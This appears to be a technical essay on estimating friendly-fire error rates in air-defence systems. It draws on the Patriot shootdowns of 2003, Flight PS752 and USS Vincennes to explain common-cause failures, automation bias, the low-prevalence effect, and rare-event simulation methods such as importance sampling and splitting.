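On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both batteries had reported an incoming missile to the command centre. The published summary of the military's findings did not explain why both batteries made the same mistake, according to NBC News' *Navy jet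 misidentified before shootdown*.

A commander who hears the same report from two batteries will naturally treat the second as confirmation, but its value depends on whether the batteries tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and each battery recognises every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. After one report, the probability that the target is a missile is 71%. If the batteries err independently, a second report raises it to 99.996%. If the second battery repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the probability rises only to 83%.

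The two batteries were watching the same aircraft with the same type of system, so there was good reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures of automated systems, includes a reporter's account of false missile tracks on the screens in a Patriot command post. Some of the tracks corresponded to nothing, and others came from American aircraft.

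In the third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board's summary. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that on 24 March, south of Najaf, the battery had locked its radar on the aircraft, a US Air Force F-16, in preparation for firing. The battery's apparent mistake helped to cause the pilot's, because a pilot would expect a radar lock to come from an enemy.

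### Why evaluators may not multiply failure rates

Suppose a battery has three safeguards against firing on a friendly aircraft: IFF, a data link to other units and the judgement of its crew. Each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 time in a million

Now suppose that a shared condition, such as an enemy attack, is present 1% of the time and makes each safeguard fail half the time. For each safeguard's average to stay at 1 in 100, its failure rate x in normal conditions must satisfy

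0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99x = 0.01

This makes x about 1 in 200. If the safeguards fail independently within each condition, the rate at which all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99x³ ≈ 0.00125

or about 1 in 800. That is 1,250 times the rate under independence, although every safeguard is exactly as reliable as before. Nearly all the joint failures happen during the 1% of the time when the shared condition is present.

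Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps much less than independence would suggest:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 396 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 800 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,600 |

Each safeguard after the first only halves the rate, so it would take 14 of these to get below the 1 in a million that three independent safeguards would achieve.

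Multiplication is still valid if each rate after the first is conditional on the earlier failures. In the example, the first safeguard fails 1% of the time. When it has failed, the second fails 25% of the time, because the first failure makes the shared condition likely. When both have failed, the third fails 49.5% of the time. The product is 1 in 800, the correct answer. In the Tornado's case, the later conditional rates were probably high. A silent jet on that descent met the criteria for a missile, and a crew with no outside picture, trained to trust the software, had little reason to overrule it.

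Separate tests of the three safeguards do not measure whether they fail together, so multiplying the results is incorrect. The calculation is tempting because it saves so much testing. By the rule of three, about 900 clean trials in all can show that each safeguard fails less than 1 time in 100. Multiplying these results seems to support a claim of 1 in a million, which would otherwise require three million clean trials of the whole chain.

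Testers can look for dependence by running the whole chain and recording every safeguard's result, even when another safeguard has already prevented the error. In the example, when the first safeguard failed, the second would also fail about a quarter of the time instead of one time in 100. Testers would notice that difference after a few dozen failures of the first safeguard. But the shared condition has to be present in the test. Without it, each safeguard would fail about 1 time in 200, independently of the others, and all three would fail together about once in 7.8 million trials. If testers suspect the right condition, they can create it deliberately. All three safeguards then fail together in one trial out of eight on average, so 23 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one joint failure.

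### Fault trees and common-cause models

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to the faults that could produce it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR gate joins faults that would each be enough. A tree for the Tornado might put four events under an AND gate: the jet looks like a missile, no valid IFF reply arrives, no other unit corrects the mistake, and the crew fires. An OR gate would go under "no valid IFF reply", because a dead transponder, a faulty interrogator or the wrong codes could each cause it.

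If the faults are independent, an analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probability is one minus the chance that none of the faults occurs, which is close to the sum when all the probabilities are small. Mistakes arise when one fault affects several branches. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no outside picture of the airspace because its communications suite was missing, and may also have been unable to get the Mode 1 codes for the same reason.

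Suppose that a battery lacks its communications suite 1% of the time, and that this alone disables both the outside picture and the Mode 1 check. Each of these two safeguards also has a separate fault that occurs 1% of the time. Each safeguard then fails 1.99% of the time, and an analyst who multiplied those two figures would conclude that both fail together 1 time in 2,500. But whenever the suite is missing, both have already failed. The correct rate is

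0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 99. A fault tree can give this answer if the analyst enters the missing suite as a single fault and connects it to both branches. It can't do so for a connection that nobody has noticed.

Common-cause models are meant to account for such connections without listing them all. The simplest, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable every safeguard at once. If each safeguard fails at rate q, all of them fail together at a rate of roughly βq, however many there are. With q at 1 in 100 and β at 10%, that rate is 1 in 1,000.

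An analyst can estimate β from a log of failures that records which ones were shared. Two shared failures out of 20 would give an estimate of 10%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 32%. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the joint rate could then be anywhere from 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 320, and collecting those 20 failures would take about 2,000 demands. The model suits identical backups, such as a row of pumps, better than a transponder, a radio link and a crew, which usually fail for different reasons. A β estimated from peacetime exercises may also be much too low for a war.

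The model in the previous example, with a named shared condition, is more flexible but requires more data, namely how often the condition occurs and how often each safeguard fails when it does. It also assumes that the safeguards fail independently of each other under that condition. If the three safeguards either all failed or all worked during an attack, the joint rate would be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 800. An analyst with no evidence about dependence can say only that the joint rate is no higher than the lowest individual rate, which is 1 in 100 in the example.

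A more radical objection is that such calculations misrepresent how accidents happen. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) reanalyses the loss of ZG710. McCarthy did the work at MIT, supervised by Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment on separately written programs. Following Leveson, he argues that risk assessments wrongly treat the initial faults as independent, when an organisation may have been drifting for years towards a state in which all of them are more likely. He adds that a serious accident can happen without any component failing, if the components interact unsafely.

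In STAMP, Leveson's alternative, the analyst starts with the constraints that should have kept a system safe, such as not firing on friendly aircraft. The analyst then asks who or what should have enforced each constraint, what information they had, and why their actions made sense to them. In Leveson's view, accidents often happen because a controller's picture of the situation no longer matches reality.

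This fits the Tornado shootdown well, since almost everything worked as designed but the battery's picture was wrong. The method doesn't produce a probability, though, so it can't replace a bound on the error rate. It seems most useful to an evaluator for finding shared conditions to include in a fault tree. McCarthy's criticism of assuming independence applies to how analysts often use fault trees, not to the trees themselves, which can include any dependence the analyst knows about.

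### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack. Unlike the Tornado, the airliner had a working transponder.

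The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) identifies four failures that led to the shootdown. After moving to a new position, the crew of a missile unit failed to realign its system with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees clockwise from its true direction (105 degrees in Iran's 2021 final report). The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, but the operator saw a target to the west-southwest flying northeast, towards Tehran. He tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. He classified the airliner as a threat and, 45 seconds after detecting it, fired a missile without the permission he needed. He fired a second missile 30 seconds later.

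According to the Iranian investigators, the shootdown would not have happened if any one of the four links had been missing. The alert made several of the links more likely at the same time, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk. If each link had a probability of 1 in 100, that calculation would give 1 in 100 million.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a team with access to classified intelligence, shows how several faults can occur together. Iran had moved mobile missile units around Tehran because it expected an attack. The Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the air-defence network had warned several times of incoming cruise missiles. The misaligned system made the airliner seem to come from the direction of Iraq, where an operator would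 expect cruise missiles to come from. The Canadian team thought that if communications did fail, the most likely reason was that the alert had overloaded the network with traffic.

The last two links also depended on the same person. A rule against firing without permission is a weaker safeguard when the operator who must obey it already believes a cruise missile is seconds away.

Iran had introduced one precaution that applied to this flight, requiring the military to approve each departure. The military cleared PS752 to start its engines 17 minutes before take-off. This clearance could protect the airliner only if the missile unit was told about it, and Iran has not shown that it was. The precaution may therefore have relied on the same overloaded network as the request for permission to fire.

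Before the shootdown, Iran's military rated the risk of misidentifying aircraft leaving Tehran as low. According to the Canadian team, the military later repeated the assessment with the chain of errors included and still concluded that the flight had been safe to operate. Multiplying several small probabilities would give that result, although Iran published few details of how it reached its ratings. Iran also reported in 2020 that the military had taken measures against each link in the chain and reduced the likelihood of a similar event to an "improbable level". Fixing each link separately may help, but it doesn't show how the whole chain would work in the next alert.

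### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Canada's investigators accepted much of the Iranian account. They thought the misalignment likely, found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the shootdown, and had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without permission. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to contact the coordination centre, and they found no evidence of jamming, which Hajizadeh had raised as a possibility.

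The main dispute is over how much of the shootdown the operator's errors explain. Iran's final report, as reproduced in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*, gives the official cause as the launch of two missiles and the damage from the first. The report attributes the launch to errors by the missile unit and treats other military actions as outside its scope. The Canadian team also blamed the command structure and the senior officials who had kept the airspace open without warning airlines.

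The team also doubted that the misalignment was enough to explain the wrong classification, because an error in direction should not have changed the target's apparent speed or hidden that it was climbing. Experts told the team that IFF equipment on Russian-made systems like this one may use a different radio band from civilian transponders. If so, an IFF query would have got no answer from any airliner, even one with a working transponder. The team could not establish whether this unit had such equipment.

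Another disagreement affects how an evaluator would count the trials. Iran's final report states that the misalignment arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 4:54 a.m., and that the system was then on standby until 6:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team found this hard to believe of a unit on high alert, and its experts said that such a short move would not normally require realignment. It concluded that the system had probably been operating during earlier departures, and that the unit's commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice the fault. The number of departing flights that the misaligned system could have tracked depends on whose account is right:

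| When the system was operating while misaligned | Departures it could have tracked | Share shot down | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6:07 (Iran's account) | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| From 4:54 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| From its arrival, around midnight | 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

The Canadian version is partly inferred from normal military practice, because Iran did not give the team access to the unit's recorders. But even the lowest figure in the table is far above the 1 in a million that an analyst would get by assigning each of the other three links a probability of 1 in 100 and multiplying. The percentages are probably too high for misaligned systems in general, since nobody would have counted these departures if the unit had not shot one down.

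## Testing the crew and the machine together

Suppose an air-defence system's software labels one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, and its crew catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. Together they misidentify one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If the crew catches only one mistake in ten, the combined rate rises to about 1 in 1,100 with the same software. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the crew corrects the software's mistakes, and whether that rate is the same in a war as in a test.

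### What the Army assumed about Patriot crews

The US Army went to war in 2003 assuming that Patriot's operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but this "was never verified empirically during testing". After that year's shootdowns, an Army manager asked how 20 years of human-factors work on the system had missed the problems behind them, and Hawley and his team went back through the old assessments and test reports. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers had not fully corrected the fault in later versions, and crews did not learn about it in training.

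The assumption was doubtful from the start, because designers had automated most of the work and left the operators whatever remained, without paying much attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The crew's job had changed from operating the system to supervising it. Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide about the British Tornado, while the British board put it at about a minute. Even a minute is a short time to find a reason to disagree with a machine that is nearly always right.

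Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People with this bias monitor the system less carefully and accept its recommendations too readily. The general who asked for Hawley's first study complained of "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

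Crews may even learn this trust from tests and exercises. By the earlier calculation, a "hostile" label that is nearly always right in a test with as many foes as friends can be wrong four times out of five in a war. A crew that accepts every label will do very well in the test and may keep the habit in war.

### The PDB-6 test

After the 2003 war, the Army developed a new version of the software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to address many of the deficiencies that had contributed to the shootdowns. It also planned to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion's command post. Soldiers trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance.

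The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required standard. Friendly-fire events were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. Hawley doesn't say how many friendly aircraft the crews saw or how many they misidentified, so an error rate can't be calculated from his account. It does show that the problems of 2003 persisted after a software release meant to fix them.

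Poor training makes such a test hard to interpret, because the errors might come from the software, the crew or both. Test planners often respond by scripting events so that weak crews can cope, and Hawley saw this often. He calls the result a hollow test, a term from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A hollow test meets the testing requirement but reveals little about the system.

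A test with poorly trained crews is still informative if the crews in the field will be no better trained. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The planners scripted the test to suit weak crews, which may have hidden errors that similar crews would make in a war.

The Army then considered a conditional release, which would put the software into use with a promise to fix it later. According to Hawley, the request contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the human-performance problems. His team came under enormous pressure to support it.

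He traces part of the problem to the Army's procedures. If a test finds a fault in the equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it before release. If it finds a fault in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but can't require a plan from them. Earlier evaluators had often dismissed human errors as training issues to fix later, and most went unfixed. An outside evaluator reading such a report should add the "training issues" back to the error count, since they endanger friendly aircraft as much as software faults do.

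Similar problems appeared in later versions. DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Pentagon testing office's report on the system for 2016, found that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 or PDB-7. In ground tests of PDB-8 with mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always classify targets properly. Its IFF function also performed worse than in PDB-7, sending too many queries. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the next operational test.

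DOT&E also repeated several recommendations that the Army had not yet carried out. It wanted Patriot tested in exercises with many aircraft of different types, and with crews whose skill varied as much as it does in the field. It also wanted flight tests in which the crew did not know when the target would launch. A crew that knows a target is coming has a good reason to treat the next suspicious track as hostile that it would not have on an ordinary day of a war.

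### How expectation moves the threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Suppose an operator uses everything known about a track to give it a single score for how threatening it looks. Friends score 0 on average and foes score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The gap of 3 is the operator's sensitivity, written d′. The operator calls a track hostile if its score is above a threshold called the criterion.

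Raising the threshold reduces false-hostile errors and increases missed threats, while the sensitivity stays the same. The threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors is

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(friends / foes) × (cost of a false-hostile error / cost of a missed threat)]

If the operator considers the two errors equally bad, the best threshold depends only on how common foes are:

| Expected share of foes | Threshold | Friends called hostile | Foes missed |
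|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.03 | 0.12% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 22% | 1.3% |

With the same eyesight and display, the operator calls about 1 friend in 800 hostile when expecting few foes, and more than 1 in 5 when expecting many. These error rates show how much expectation can matter, though they are far higher than a real battery's.

The operator's threshold for calling an object hostile depends on the share of foes they expect, which may be very different from the true share. Suppose an operator who expects 90% foes meets 10,000 objects, of which only 100 are foes. The operator will call about 2,200 of the 9,900 friends hostile. An operator who knew the true share would call only 12 of them hostile.

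Fear of missing a threat can have the same effect as a mistaken expectation. If only 1% of objects are foes but the operator thinks missing a threat would be 99 times worse than calling a friend hostile, the two ratios in the formula cancel. The threshold falls back to 1.5, and the operator calls 6.7% of friends hostile.

Automated aids also have thresholds. Wickens (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describes alerting systems by their sensitivity and by the threshold that determines whether they make more misses or more false alerts. A crew that uses such an aid applies its own threshold to the aid's output. An engineer who lowers the aid's threshold to catch more missiles relies on the crew to reject the extra false alerts, and only a test of both together can show whether the crew does so.

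### Experiments with rare targets

People don't calculate an ideal threshold, but in experiments their thresholds move in roughly the predicted direction. When targets become rare, people miss more of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined this effect in visual search in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their experiment missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

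People can be even more likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people played a game searching for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts doing their real jobs seem to show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

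| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in flagged healthy cases could be due to chance. The settings also differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But all six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible.

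Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches for targets that were present about half the time with their searches for rarer targets. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

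The true shift may be smaller. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

These results suggest that an air-defence test full of foes will overstate the false-hostile rate in the field and understate the rate of missed threats. But the direction of the effect depends partly on what people learn about their mistakes, so it would be risky to assume that such a test overstates the risk of friendly fire.

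In the combined data, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments, by Levari and others, in which people got no such feedback and did the opposite, widening a category to include more borderline cases as it became rare. A battery crew on a long watch may get little prompt feedback about the tracks it classifies, so it might start to see threats in ordinary aircraft. The laboratory results come mostly from tasks in which 2% to 5% of trials had a target, while the ratio of 4,000 friends to one foe in Iraq is equivalent to 0.025%.

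Long quiet periods may also weaken attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets present 10% and 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If attention also wanders during a watch, a short test with alert crews could miss errors that appear after many uneventful hours.

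### Experiments with common foes

Other experiments reverse the mix, so that foes are common and friends rare. Many use the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people respond as fast as they can to frequent items and hold back when a rare one appears. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) gave 30 people four versions, in which 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the items required a response. The higher the percentage, the faster people responded. In *Real life does not always get in the way*, Edgar (2020) notes that as people speed up in such tasks, they usually respond more often to items they should have left alone.

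Researchers have tried similar mixes with people in place of symbols. In Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues' *Friendly fire and the proportion of friends to foes* (2014), seven university students cleared a building floor in a small-arms simulation with different proportions of friends and foes. Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, gave participants infrared-emitting guns and had research assistants play the friends and foes. They concluded that the task may be a useful model of friendly fire and that the effect appeared disproportionately greater when foes were more common. Their first experiment also had only seven participants, too few to show how large the effect would be among soldiers.

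*Examining cognition in action* (2025) found that soldiers' results on laboratory tests of attention predicted their performance in augmented-reality combat drills, including one in which they had to decide whether to shoot. Such tests could help an army choose whom to train further, but they don't provide an error rate for combat.

Results under mental strain are mixed. Edgar describes one study in which a memory task made people worse at shooting the right targets but did not make them shoot friends more often. In another, the same task made people respond more often to items they should have ignored.

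Psychologists also disagree about why people respond to the rare items. Some think people are too ready to respond, while others think they briefly stop noticing what they are looking at. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) favour the first explanation in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*. If they are right, a short enforced delay before firing might prevent some errors. The delay would probably help less in a missile battery, where the crew already has several seconds to decide and may believe a wrong label the whole time.

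The main lesson of both groups of experiments for an evaluator is that a crew's error rate depends on the mix of friends and foes in the test. The corrections for changed class frequencies described earlier assume that the error rate within each class stays the same, but it may change if the crew knows or guesses the mix.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded its radar measurements and its operators' actions, so investigators could compare the data with the crew's reports second by second. According to *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the airliner climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet, and its transponder sent only a civilian code. The crew had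 reported an Iranian F-14 fighter and, shortly before the captain fired, said that it was descending towards them.

The "F-14" identification came from a misplaced IFF reading. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but his IFF equipment kept querying the area near the airport. He then saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

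The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing, or called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes. Two Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment". Once the petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The officer who passed the reports to the captain didn't check them against the console in front of him, where he could have seen the correct altitude.

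Simple signal detection theory assumes that expectation changes the threshold but not the evidence. On the Vincennes, expectation may have changed the evidence as well. If so, a calculation that assumes fixed sensitivity would understate how much worse a crew can perform under attack.

The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend. Recent experience also supported this expectation. Of the 150 challenges US ships in the area had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet one air traffic control centre in the region handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Most airliners never came to a crew's attention as possible threats, so crews had little practice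 with those that did.

Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger flight, and its captain judged it no threat. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the airliner was not flying straight at the Sides and the Sides was not firing at boats. But it suggests that the two ships reached different conclusions more because of their situations and crews than because of their radar data.

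### The objection from hindsight

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that the crew's errors had probably not changed the outcome. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. Without the false F-14 report, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, disagreed about the descent report, which he thought "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

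Crowe's objection is persuasive. Investigators had the recordings, plenty of time and the knowledge that the aircraft was an airliner, so the correct display stands out in their account. The captain was dealing with conflicting reports, a jammed gun and large display screens that did not show altitude.

Memory can also distort events in the crew's favour. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to Fogarty, one of them was remembering its altitude from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling towards the sea. Without the recordings, their agreement would have looked like good evidence that the aircraft was descending to attack.

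Official accounts also contained errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but the investigation contradicted both claims. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* places the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters during the battle, although the crew had told the aircraft by radio that the ship was in international waters.

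Hindsight matters much more for assigning blame than for estimating an error rate. The ship misidentified an airliner whether or not the mistake was reasonable. If Crowe was right that no prudent captain would have acted differently, an evaluator has more reason to worry, because other good crews would make the same mistake in the same situation.

Investigators examined these recordings because an airliner had crashed. Nobody knows how often crews had misreported an altitude when no crash followed, so we can't tell from this case whether such mistakes were rare.

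### Measuring how well a crew corrects the machine

Fogarty recommended mixing target drones on airliner-like flight paths with simulated attackers in live missile exercises. Testers could go further and deliberately label some friendly tracks as hostile to measure how often crews catch the error. If a crew caught all of 29 such labels, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10. If the software mislabels 1 friendly track in 1,000, it would take about 29,000 friendly tracks to produce 29 wrong labels naturally.

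But inserting wrong labels changes what the crew expects. A crew that meets 29 of them in an afternoon will soon stop trusting the software, so its results will be a poor guide to how a crew behaves after a month of only correct labels. It would be better to show one wrong label to each of 29 crews, after a long run of correct ones. Evans and colleagues' clinical study suggests that this is possible. Each radiologist saw about eight inserted cases over nine months, and none reported recognising one as out of place.

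Even then, 29 crews from the same school may share the same bad habit, so they provide less evidence than 29 independent trials. Testers also need to include real threats with correct labels, because a crew that rejected every "hostile" label would pass every trial in which that label was false.

The hardest condition to reproduce is the belief that an attack is under way. Crews who correct every wrong label on a quiet day might accept most of them minutes after a missile warning. Testers would need separate trials for that situation, with warnings the crews find credible and their launchers safely disconnected. If the crews know the launchers are disconnected, the result will probably be too optimistic, since they know that a mistake can't kill anyone and that no missile is coming for them.

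## Simulation, searching for failures and extrapolation

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, saw simulators as the way to show a Patriot battalion enough friendly aircraft. In its 2005 report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, it called for more hardware-in-the-loop simulators, which feed artificial signals to real equipment. It wanted them to simulate realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

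Even a good simulator of this kind would be too slow to measure very low error rates directly, because real equipment runs in real time. Suppose it presents 50 friendly aircraft at once and each takes five minutes to fly past. Running continuously, it tests 14,400 aircraft a day, so the three million error-free trials needed to support a claim of 1 in a million would take nearly seven months. The 50 aircraft in one simulated sky are also not independent trials. An evaluator who can't wait that long can run the hard cases more often than they really occur, search for failures deliberately, or extrapolate from tracks that came close to failing.

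### Running the hard cases more often

Importance sampling uses the reweighting described earlier to correct for deliberately oversampling dangerous situations. Call the probability of a situation x in the field p(x), and its probability in the test q(x). After N trials, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × errorᵢ

where errorᵢ is 1 if trial i ended in a misidentification and 0 if it didn't. On average this equals the true rate, as long as the test gives some chance to every situation in which the system can err.

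Suppose a battery misidentifies aircraft only when three conditions coincide: the aircraft's transponder is silent (1% of flights), the aircraft is descending towards the battery (5%), and the crew has just had a missile warning (2%). If the conditions are independent, they coincide in 1 flight in 100,000. If the battery misidentifies one in ten of those aircraft, its overall error rate is 1 in a million flights.

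Testers now make each condition occur half the time. All three coincide in one trial out of eight, so 8,000 trials produce about 1,000 such flights and 100 errors. Each error has a weight of

(0.01/0.5) × (0.05/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) = 0.00008

and the estimate is 100 × 0.00008 / 8,000, or 1 in a million. Its standard error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million flights to reach the same precision, 12,500 times as many.

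The weights are only as accurate as the frequencies used to calculate them. If half of all transponder silences happened during missile warnings, perhaps because of jamming, the three conditions would coincide 25 times as often as assumed. The trial results would be the same, but the estimate would be 25 times too low.

The method also depends on errors occurring where the testers expect them. Suppose the battery also misidentifies 1 in a million ordinary flights, those with none of the three conditions. They make up 92% of flights in the field, so the true error rate is about 1.9 in a million. But only one trial in eight is an ordinary flight, so an error there has a weight of 7.4, about 90,000 times the weight of an error in the other trials. Over many tests, the estimates average out to the true rate, but in 999 tests out of 1,000 no such error occurs and the estimate stays near 1 in a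 million, about half the true rate. In the remaining test, it jumps to about 1 in 1,100, nearly 500 times too high.

Testers who got the low estimate would have no reason to doubt it, since they would have seen 100 errors and calculated a standard error of 10%. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that the usual algorithms can badly underestimate a complex system's failure rate while every standard check looks fine. One such algorithm, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the trials that came closest to failing. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. A version of the method that sampled too narrowly missed the third region and gave a biased estimate.

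Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the whole failure region, including some safe cases, and estimate the probability that a case falls inside it. The bound is guaranteed only if making a failing case more extreme never makes it safe. That may not hold for an air-defence battery, since a jet could match a missile's profile at one speed but not at a higher one.

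A simpler precaution is to bound the error rate on ordinary flights separately. If 1,000 of them produce no errors, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 333 by the rule of three. The 8,000 trials therefore measure the suspected problem precisely but give very little assurance about anything else.

### Splitting, and proving part of the problem away

Splitting methods break one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. They need a score for how close each trial came to failure, such as how well a friendly track matched the profile of a missile. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the score, and τ is the level at which the system makes an error, then

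P(score ≥ τ) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ | score ≥ last level)

The factors can be multiplied because each is conditional on the one before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the adaptive version, which sets the levels as it goes. Testers might simulate 1,000 friendly flights, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy each one ten times with small random changes. They then keep the 100 highest-scoring new flights and repeat. If the sixth round reaches the error threshold, the estimated rate is (1/10)⁶, or 1 in a million, from about 6,000 flights. If the flights in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million flights to match it. The real error would be larger because copies of the same flight resemble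 each other.

The method works badly when failures happen without warning. If a jet's transponder suddenly loses power, the flight's score may be ordinary until that moment, and the algorithm may discard the flight long before it becomes dangerous.

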